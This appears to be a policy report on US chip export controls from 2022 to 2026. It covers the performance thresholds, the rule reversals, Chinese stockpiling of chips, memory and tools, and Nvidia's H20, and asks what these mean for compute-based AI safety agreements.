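# Reversals in US chip export controls and their credibility as a tool for AI safety

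## How chip export controls work and why AI safety proposals depend on them

Export controls are rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries, buyers or uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips used to train and run advanced AI models, with China as the main target. The stated reasons were Chinese military modernisation and surveillance, not AI safety. The controls still matter to people who work on AI safety, because many of their proposals for international agreements assume that governments can count, allocate and withhold advanced chips. Since 2022, however, the US government has tightened and loosened its rules, suspended one, and left another formally in place without enforcing it. An agreement would need a more stable basis, or some reason to think that the instability does little harm.

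### Who makes the rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president the power to regulate exports and assigned most of the work to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out. Commerce keeps the list of controlled items, requires licences for them and has sole responsibility for investigating violations, according to a May 2026 legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

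Other departments take part, sometimes heavily. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that Defense, State, Energy and Commerce jointly decided that an older measure of computer performance should be replaced because it no longer kept up with chip design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on rented computing, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the bureau's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff.

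The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change export controls without a vote in Congress or advance warning. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments. BIS relied on that exemption in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on the day of publication and loosened the license review policy for some chips from Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips.

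Officials have a decent argument for imposing controls quickly. When companies complained that the 2022 rule gave them no time to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. But the same procedure lets later officials loosen the controls just as quickly.

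### What a licence decides

A licence is permission for a particular export. The exporter names the item, the buyer and the use, and BIS decides together with other agencies. Putting a chip on the control list only means that the exporter has to apply for a licence, and approval depends on the licensing policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without that default.

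The January 2026 change moved Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power from a policy of refusal by default to a softer one, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. But Paul Triolo, a technology consultant and Asia Society fellow who is critical of the controls, noted that as of late February officials had not approved any H200 exports. He blames the conditions in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* for this.

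A suspended rule stays on the books, but companies need not follow it for a time. The clearest case is the Affiliates Rule, which from September 29, 2025 extended the Entity List's licence requirements to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones (International Trade Insights, 2025). Six weeks later BIS suspended it under a trade deal with China, with November 9, 2026 as the first end date (Federal Register, 2025). In *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs warned clients that BIS could bring the rule back with a short notice if Washington thought Beijing was failing to meet its commitments.

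Commerce can also stop enforcing a rule without suspending it. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told staff not to enforce the rule. GAO concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the federal regulations until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm analysis, describes a long period in which nobody was sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

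### How the rules measure a chip

US rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform each second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. In practice, TPP is the number of trillions of operations per second on the data sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts.

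The rule uses only a chip's speed on dense data. Many chips can skip some of the zeros in "sparse" data, which roughly doubles their speed, and manufacturers like to advertise this higher figure on their data sheets.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Some weaker chips also need one, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 need a licence if their density is 1.6 or more, and those between 1,600 and 2,400 need one if it is 3.2 or more. The January 2026 policy added a higher TPP threshold of 21,000, above which the presumption of denial still applies.

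Three Nvidia chips fall on different sides of these lines:

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Just under 2,400 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Above 4,800, below 21,000 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | Above 21,000 |

The H20 figure comes from TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market, and it falls 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the same as the older H100. According to a copy of the H100 data sheet, Manuals.plus' *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, that speed halves to 1,979 trillion without sparsity.

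*NVIDIA DC Chips Comparison*, by the-dsvolk, lists the B200 at 4,500 but labels the number sparse. If that were correct, the chip's TPP would be 18,000, below the upper threshold. But the label looks wrong. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s and forfeit 1.7 times the processing performance gained. Those estimates imply that a B200 has roughly 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, or a TPP close to 36,000.

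Published comparisons often get these details wrong. TechInsights reports that the H200 is thirteen times as fast as the H20, but it compares a sparse figure for the H200 with a dense one for the H20. Using the same type of figure for both chips, the ratio is 6.7, consistent with the "over six times" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A second Institute for Progress analysis puts the H200 at almost ten times the threshold, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold, but the H200 is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

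TPP measures only arithmetic, while running a finished model (inference) depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* (Becher, 2025) lists the H20's memory bandwidth as 4.0 terabytes per second, not far short of the H200's 4.8. A chip with a low TPP can still be very useful, so the 2026 policy also limits memory bandwidth.

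### Why computing hardware looks governable

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the computing hardware it needs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) credits the basic argument to 2024 work by Sastry and colleagues and by Heim and colleagues. They found that hardware has three advantages over other things a regulator might try to control, such as data, algorithms and trained models.

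- Computing is detectable. Large training runs need buildings full of machines that draw a great deal of power. BLOOM, a language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training.
- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to ship a chip, whereas an algorithm is easy to copy once it is out.
- It is quantifiable. Operations are a rough proxy for what a model can do, and the EU's AI Act already applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 of them.

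The supply chain helps too. Few firms make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a government has few places to watch.

Several treaty proposals build on export controls. Ansari quotes Belfield, who saw the US rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" and proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose chip registries and chips that halt after a set number of operations.

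Excludability seems the weakest of the three advantages. A data centre draws power regardless of government policy, but exclusion lasts only while the supplier refuses to sell and nobody else can fill the gap. Export controls also have no built-in way to track where a chip goes after the sale or who rents time on it. Ansari reports an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. He argues that the concentration of chipmaking may not last much longer than that. If unstable controls push China to build its own industry sooner, there will be less time to introduce these chips while chipmaking is still concentrated.

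### Threats, assurances and the responses to doubt

In a deal that uses chips as leverage, a government promises to cut off chips if the other side breaks a condition and to keep supplying them if the other side meets it. Threat credibility is how strongly others believe the first promise, and assurance credibility is how strongly they believe the second.

Chip export controls can help enforce an AI safety agreement only if a country's access to chips depends on whether it complies. If a country breaks the agreement and keeps its access, the threat of controls is empty. If it complies but loses access anyway because of an unrelated dispute, it has no reason to comply next time and some reason to develop another source of chips. This second failure tends to get less attention, but it does as much damage as the first.

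A government makes its next threat less credible if it lifts a chip ban for nothing in return, and its next assurance less credible if it blocks a chip that a company designed to comply with the rules. Relaxing a rule because the other side kept its word makes the government's assurances more credible, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule was at least structured that way. The concessions a government can get for its chips depend on the credibility of both its threats and its assurances, and on how badly the other side needs the chips.

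A buyer who doubts future supply can stockpile by buying more chips, memory or chipmaking tools than it currently needs. Stockpiling is most useful when a supply cut-off is believable and its date is known or easy to guess.

Domestic substitution, the replacement of imported chips, tools and software with locally made ones, is slower and harder to undo. Triolo argues that the controls "demonstrably accelerated" it in China. Some acceleration is plausible, but Beijing was also pursuing self-reliance for its own reasons, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Becher reports that Baidu and Tencent kept investing in Chinese chips even after Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, which suggests that resuming sales does not restore buyers' trust in the supply.

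Racing is the response that matters most for safety. Developers who think a rival may get there first have a reason to develop AI faster or with less care. Triolo, who is sceptical of the idea, describes a belief among US officials that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Controls based on that belief may persuade Beijing that it is in a race. Effective controls may also slow China's AI development, so the net effect could go either way.

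### Reversals and updates, October 2022 to December 2026

A policy reversal undoes or suspends an earlier decision to tighten or loosen controls, while an update changes the rules but keeps their aim. For example, BIS updated its 2022 chip limits a year later, after Nvidia had modified its chips to fit under them. Some official announcements only confirm existing rules. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) covers guidance that confirmed a requirement from 2023.

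The April 2025 change is harder to classify. Commerce told Nvidia, AMD and Intel that chips it had previously allowed them to export now needed licences, with a presumption of denial. This report counts the change as an update because its aim was the same as in 2022, but a Chinese buyer of H20s could reasonably have called it a broken promise. Classifying changes by their aim captures Washington's intentions better than the damage to assurance.

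By this test, every reversal happened in May 2025 or later and loosened the controls. Morrison Foerster nevertheless sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". By Triolo's count, BIS has also put more than a thousand Chinese firms on the Entity List since 2022, too many to date individually.

| Date | Change | Direction | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
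| October 7, 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools for China | Tightening | First rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 17, 2023 | New TPP and density thresholds take effect | Tightening | Update | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2024 | Further controls on advanced computing and chipmaking tools | Tightening | Update | Triolo |
| January 13, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule takes effect | Tightening | Update | GAO |
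| April 2025 | H20 and similar chips need licences, with a presumption of denial | Tightening | Update | Triolo |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Suspension | Reversal | GAO |
| July 2025 | Administration promises licences for the H20 and AMD's MI308 | Loosening | Reversal | Becher |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15 percent of China chip revenue for licences | Loosening | Reversal | Becher |
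| September 29, 2025 | Affiliates Rule takes effect | Tightening | Update | International Trade Insights |
| November 10, 2025 | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule begins | Suspension | Reversal | Federal Register |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves H200 sales to China | Loosening | Reversal | Becher |
| January 15, 2026 | H200 class moves to case-by-case review | Loosening | Reversal | Bureau of Industry and Security |
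| May 31, 2026 | BIS confirms that the 2023 licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Clarification | Update | Crowell & Moring |
| November 19, 2026 | New licence rules for remote access and for chips to five more countries | Tightening | Update | Morrison Foerster |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosening | Reversal | Morrison Foerster |

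## The chip thresholds of 2022 to 2024 and buying ahead of the deadline

The US reversed none of its chip controls before 2025, but Chinese companies already had good reason to buy early. They could still buy Nvidia's A800 chip for about ten months after officials realised that it defeated the purpose of the October 2022 rule. They could also buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, for four months after the press reported a plan to restrict it.

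### The A800 and H800

In 2022 the A100 was Nvidia's best chip on the market, and the company was preparing full production of a stronger one, the H100. US officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy H100s, according to The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. In August the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell either chip to China. Nvidia had been expecting $400 million of Chinese sales in a quarter, Fortune (2023) reported, so it had a strong reason to look for something it could still sell there.

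The October rule gave Nvidia precise limits to design around. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) puts the second limit at 600 gigabytes per second. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips.

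A chip that stayed under either limit could go to China freely. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think tank report that draws on unnamed government and industry sources, officials had considered this gap but assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a chip for it. Until then, they expected Chinese customers to have to rely on the V100, a chip from 2017. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips and can blow them after manufacture, usually to switch off a defective part. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their connections without reducing their processing power, and sold them as A800s. The H800, an H100 with slower connections, needed only minor redesign.

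The A800 exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but did not correct it until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China for the year to October 31, 2023. That total includes chips that few people use for AI, so it is an upper limit on what Chinese AI developers spent directly with Nvidia. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory, later reported training its V3 model on H800s.

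### The corrections of 2023 and 2024

Officials argued for months over where to set the new threshold. One person told The Wire China that the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House refused. The final rule removed connection speed as a criterion and used total processing performance and performance density instead. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) credits the Bureau of Industry and Security with unusual agility for revising its thresholds within a year.

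Slower connections no longer exempted the A800 and H800, which had kept the processing power of the originals. In a filing on October 17, Nvidia (2023) listed both among the chips that now needed licences, along with the A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip that fits under the new limits.

The December 2024 rule dealt with what China needs to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted US tools and parts for advanced Chinese chip factories since 2022 (BIS, 2022). The new rule added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the restrictions and claimed authority over more chipmaking tools made abroad with US technology, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, home to two of the five largest toolmakers.

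### Chips bought early

The best-known early purchase came before any of these rules. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Only four other Chinese companies had as many, all of them large technology firms. Liang Wenfeng, who runs both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, described a gradual build-up from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and said he wanted to run larger experiments. By his account, High-Flyer bought the chips to use them rather than to stockpile them, but controls on new sales could not affect chips it already owned.

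The orders of 2023 look more like stockpiling. By August of that year, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023, for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Malay Mail (2023) took these figures from the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the orders. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* attributes the orders to fear of new restrictions. But in Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, Nvidia said that internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead. Both explanations are probably true in part, since demand for AI chips was booming everywhere in 2023.

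Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese orders for 2024 had passed $5 billion and that Nvidia was trying to deliver some of them before the new rule was due to take effect in mid-November. On October 24, Nvidia disclosed that officials had brought the restrictions into force immediately. The restrictions therefore applied before Nvidia could fill the orders, and much of what Chinese customers had ordered may never have arrived.

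### Memory and chip dies

Officials handled HBM differently. Chinese companies had been buying more of it since early 2024, according to Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources. One of them said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The sources could not say how much the buyers had stored. Bloomberg reported the planned restrictions in August, BIS announced them on December 2, and companies had until December 31 to comply fully.

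The largest estimate of the stockpile comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. It puts China's total at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including seven million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Elsewhere, the same article and Notebookcheck both describe the rush as lasting a quarter. If some of the seven million stacks left Korea in October or November, their buyers were acting on press reports rather than a published date.

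CSIS reached a similar conclusion by asking people in the industry, who said Huawei had stored enough HBM for at least a full year of planned production. Both organizations found that the stockpile was large, but the exact number of stacks depends on SemiAnalysis's modelling.

Huawei also obtained a large supply of dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go inside a packaged chip. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2020, but Huawei then ordered through shell companies, and TSMC made the dies without finding out who the customer was. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei received more than two million dies for its Ascend AI chips, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, described by Notebookcheck, found TSMC dies and Korean memory inside.

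Each 910C needs two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of the chips survive final assembly, so two million dies would yield about 750,000 working chips. Huawei got the dies by breaking a ban that already applied to it, which shows weak enforcement more than buying ahead of a deadline. But once in China, the dies served the same purpose as a legal stockpile.

### Chipmaking tools

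Several organisations have tried to measure China's purchases of chipmaking tools, and they count different things. Cao, Hsiao, *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* and Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar* report Chinese customs figures. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, uses sales data that congressional staff collected from the five leading toolmakers. The industry association SEMI (2026) compiles its members' billings.

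| Period | Purchases | Change | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $4.3 billion | Up nearly 80% on October 2022 | Imports, including tools for flat panels | Cao |
| 2023 | $27.4 billion | Up 46% on 2022 | Imports of tools for integrated circuits only | Hsiao |
| January to July 2024 | $25.9 billion | Up 44% on 2023, up 20% on 2022 | Imports of chipmaking tools | Mobile World Live |
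| 2024 | $38 billion | Up 66% on 2022 | Five toolmakers' sales and services, by company fiscal year | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | Down 0.5% on 2024 | All equipment billings in China | SEMI |

Imports in the first seven months of 2023 were unusually low, so the increase in early 2024 is smaller when measured against 2022. The totals do not separate tools in storage from tools in use, and many of the tools make ordinary chips. The totals are consistent with stockpiling but cannot show how much occurred.

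Individual companies give better evidence. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, bought Dutch lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, because it expected the Netherlands to restrict their export. By late 2024 it had enough for 85,000 advanced wafers a month, industry sources told CSIS. Yet it was producing only about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, its most advanced process in volume production. SMIC lacked US tools for etching, deposition and inspection, so it could not use much of its lithography stockpile to make more 7-nanometre wafers.

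Gaps between countries' rules make this kind of buying easier. Patel and colleagues write that when Washington restricts a tool, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. The Dutch announced lithography restrictions in June 2023 that took effect on January 1, 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*, imports of Dutch systems surged between those dates and were still 256 percent above the previous year's level in the first two months of 2024.

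### When a spare chip is worth buying

A buyer who can still get chips has to decide whether to pay for some that it does not need yet. A simple rule is to buy a spare chip when

(probability of cut-off) × (loss from lacking the chip) > cost of holding it

In an example with invented figures, a company would lose $40,000 if it needed another chip after a cut-off and had none. Holding a spare costs $10,000, counting the money tied up, storage and the chip's falling value. At a 30 percent risk of a cut-off, the expected loss without a spare is $12,000, so the company should buy one. At a 10 percent risk, the expected loss is $4,000, so it should not. The break-even risk is 25 percent.

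An announced deadline raises the probability to nearly 100 percent. The expected loss is then almost the full $40,000, so the company should buy spares until it runs out of money, suppliers or uses for them.

A temporary loosening has a similar effect. The company cannot legally buy chips under a lasting ban, and it has no reason to hold spares under a permission that it expects to last, when the risk of another ban might be 10 percent. But if Washington allows sales and the company sees a 60 percent chance of another ban, the expected loss rises to $24,000, well above the holding cost, so the company should buy spares while sales are legal.

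The risk also affects how many spares the company buys. The first spare protects its most valuable work, and each later one prevents a smaller loss. At a 30 percent risk, another spare is worth buying only if it would prevent a loss of at least about $33,000. At 60 percent, that threshold drops to about $17,000, so more spares are worth buying. Companies can therefore buy more chips during a short window than they would over the same months under a stable permission. This may have happened with the H20 in 2025, when Washington banned it in April and promised licences again in July.

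A rush to buy chips before a deadline makes an AI safety agreement harder to enforce afterwards, because a buyer with spare chips loses less from the next cut-off and so has less reason to comply when threatened with one. The rule omits some factors that would limit a rush, such as rising prices and a supplier having no chips to spare.

### How quickly a stockpile loses value

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that state-of-the-art chips "are hard to stockpile" because new generations make them outdated within years or even months. His proposed chip treaty depends on this, since a country that could rely on old chips would not fear losing access to new ones.

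The pace of improvement partly supports his argument. A common rule of thumb is that computing performance per dollar doubles about every two years, so a stored chip loses roughly 30 percent of its competitive value in the first year and half after two. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of the older H100. The gap in total computing power grows much faster, because the leading companies also buy more chips. CSIS cites an estimate that the computing resources used for AI were growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a company that matched the leader today and then bought nothing would have about 5 percent of the leader's computing power after two years.

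But a buyer under export controls has to compare an old Nvidia chip with whatever it can still get, not with Nvidia's newest chip. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60 percent as well as the H100. A stored H100 was therefore still better in 2025 than the best Chinese alternative. The comparison will have shifted since then, because Huawei's flagship for 2026 is the newer Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI.

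Older chips also stay useful for longer than "months" suggests. SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's computing power in early 2025 still included 10,000 A100s, a number High-Flyer had exceeded by mid-2022. Amazon's rental price for H100s even rose in early 2025, after DeepSeek's models became popular. Ageing also changes the calculation above very little. The 2023 orders imply a price of about $10,000 for an A800, so a holding cost of $10,000 already equals the loss from writing off the whole chip, and even at that cost a 30 percent risk justified buying it.

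Better software also works against the ageing of stockpiled chips. The estimate that CSIS cites also has algorithms improving about threefold a year, so after two years a fixed set of chips could do the work of about nine times as many. A country living off its stockpile therefore falls behind the leader while its own models keep getting more capable. Belfield's argument is about staying competitive at the frontier, where it mostly holds, but it is much weaker if the agreement is meant to stop anyone from building a model above some fixed level of danger.

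The argument also applies only to finished chips, and much of the stockpiling from 2022 to 2024 was of memory and chipmaking tools. Chinese buyers in 2024 mostly wanted HBM2E memory, which was already two generations old, because it was good enough for Huawei's chips. Patel and colleagues note that some of ASML's older lithography machines can still make 7-nanometre chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP points out that chipmakers rely on toolmakers to maintain their tools, so withholding service might reduce the value of a tool stockpile faster than technical progress does.

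### Deadlines and doubt

When a deadline is announced, purchases should surge until that date, then slump as buyers use up their stock. Buyers acting out of doubt start before there is any rule to react to and continue for as long as they feel unsure.

The HBM shipments of December 2024 are the clearest example of companies rushing to beat a deadline, and Nvidia's attempt at early deliveries in autumn 2023 is another. The HBM purchases of early 2024 came before any announcement, so uncertainty about future controls must explain some of them. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, is the best example of stockpiling because of uncertainty alone. It expected the United States to put it on the Entity List and stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, but it had still not been listed by September 2025.

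Total spending on tools is harder to interpret. In mid-2025 SEMI forecast that China's purchases would fall from their 2024 record of $49.5 billion, as one would expect after a rush to beat a deadline, yet they barely changed. Continuing doubt could explain this, but so could ordinary expansion, and SEMI cites investment in mature chips and some advanced capacity.

The difference matters because the two kinds of buying call for opposite remedies. Officials can cut a rush short by bringing a rule into force early, as they did with the ban on the A800 and H800 in October 2023, about three weeks before its planned date. CSIS calls the slow, leaky approach to HBM "an egregious failure", and on its own terms that seems fair. But banning products at such short notice also gives buyers a reason to worry about every chip, memory part and tool that is still legal. This raises the probability of a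 cut-off in the calculation above and makes it more sensible to hold spares all the time. To reduce this second kind of buying, the government would have to persuade buyers that some supplies will continue.

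## Nvidia's H20: banned, allowed again and then refused by China in 2025

Until April 2025, the H20 was the American AI chip that Chinese companies could buy most reliably, because its performance was below the 2023 export limits and it needed no licence. The US government blocked sales in April, promised in July to allow them again and granted some licences in August. By then, the Chinese government was telling companies not to buy the chip.

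### From the April letter to the August licences

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In a securities filing that month, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on April 14 they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and the final charge was $4.5 billion.

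The worry about supercomputers had some basis. Reuters' *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that thought the machine DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably already broke US limits. But the timing suggested that the trade war played a part too. April 9 was also the day the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, as Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out. By July, BIS had not published a rule to back up its letter.

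Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump on July 10. Four days later Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. Officials gave conflicting explanations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested the change was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Officials also said for the first time that they had always meant to use the April ban as leverage in negotiations. If so, the ban had a purpose beyond updating the 2022 controls to serve their original aim.

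Rhodium Group distinguishes foundational controls, which limit what China can build, from transactional controls, which serve as leverage in negotiations. The government has to keep a foundational control in place for it to work, but it must be willing to lift a transactional one. Officials presented the H20 ban as foundational in April and as transactional in July. They had not publicly said what Beijing could do to have it lifted.

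On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The regulator based the summons on China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors.

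In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were informally advising companies against buying the H20, but companies still placed large orders in early 2025. On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described notices that Chinese authorities had sent to a range of companies "over the past few weeks". According to its unnamed sources, the notices discouraged use of the chip in general, most strongly for government and national security work.

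Washington granted licences that month for certain H20 products and certain Chinese customers. On September 15, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding against Nvidia. According to Nvidia (2025), the regulator found that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, as US controls required, and that this broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

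### Two theories of what a chip limit is for

The Biden administration's approach, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place", capped the performance of the chips China could buy and relied on American progress to widen the US lead. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20, and the next-generation B200 has about 15 times, so the gap more than doubled without any further tightening of the controls.

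The best argument for a fixed level is that if Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, an H20 sold in China adds to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Huawei probably could sell them all, since estimates of its 2025 output ran from 200,000 chips to somewhat over 700,000, while Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million of its latest generation by July. The H20 is also good at inference, and Rhodium Group argues that China needs a great deal of inference capacity to spread AI through its factories and services. If the argument was right, a ban would leave Chinese developers short of computing power, and lifting it would relieve the shortage without hurting Huawei much.

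Under a sliding scale, Washington raises the limit as Chinese chips improve, so that Nvidia can always offer something slightly better than Huawei. A fixed limit, by contrast, no longer denies China anything once a Chinese chip passes it, and only shields Huawei from competition. A sliding scale also takes advantage of CUDA, the Nvidia software that developers use to program its chips, which Rhodium Group judges far easier to use and maintain than Huawei's equivalent. Lutnick said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack".

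Supporters of the sliding scale therefore expected Chinese companies to buy American chips again as soon as they could, which would leave Huawei with fewer customers and keep China dependent on US supply. That dependence would also help to enforce an AI agreement, because the threat of losing American chips only matters to a country that uses them.

Rhodium Group argued that if Washington loosens its limits whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing gains twice from supporting Huawei, because it gets a better Chinese chip and permission to buy a better American one. The theory that cheap competition from Nvidia will slow Huawei's growth also assumes that Beijing will let Chinese companies choose their own supplier. And it still requires strict controls on chipmaking tools, since freely available tools would speed up Huawei's growth.

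### Orders, cancellations and Nvidia's accounts

Chinese demand for the H20 was strong before the ban. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been increasing their orders because DeepSeek's cheap models were popular, according to Nellis, a Reuters journalist. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that began on January 27, all from the roughly ten weeks before the licence requirement took effect. The popularity of DeepSeek's models is enough to explain the increase, though some customers may also have bought early for fear of a ban.

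The government gave no grace period. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's May earnings call, Nvidia could not fill about $8 billion of orders in the following quarter. It sold about $650 million of its H20 stock to a customer outside China, which let it recover $180 million of its earlier write-down (Nvidia, 2025).

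After the August licences, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the coming quarter if geopolitical issues eased, according to Fortune (2025). The company left these sales out of its official forecast. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress reported H20 sales of about $50 million, about 1 percent of the August figure.

| Quarter ending | Legal position of the H20 | H20 sales to China | Sales blocked or hoped for | Source |
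|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | No licence needed until April 9 | $4.6 billion | $2.5 billion blocked | Nvidia; Computer Weekly |
| July 27, 2025 | Licence needed, no sales allowed yet | None | About $8 billion blocked | Nvidia; VectorShift |
| October 26, 2025 | Licences for some products and customers | About $50 million | Up to $5 billion hoped for | Nvidia; Fortune |

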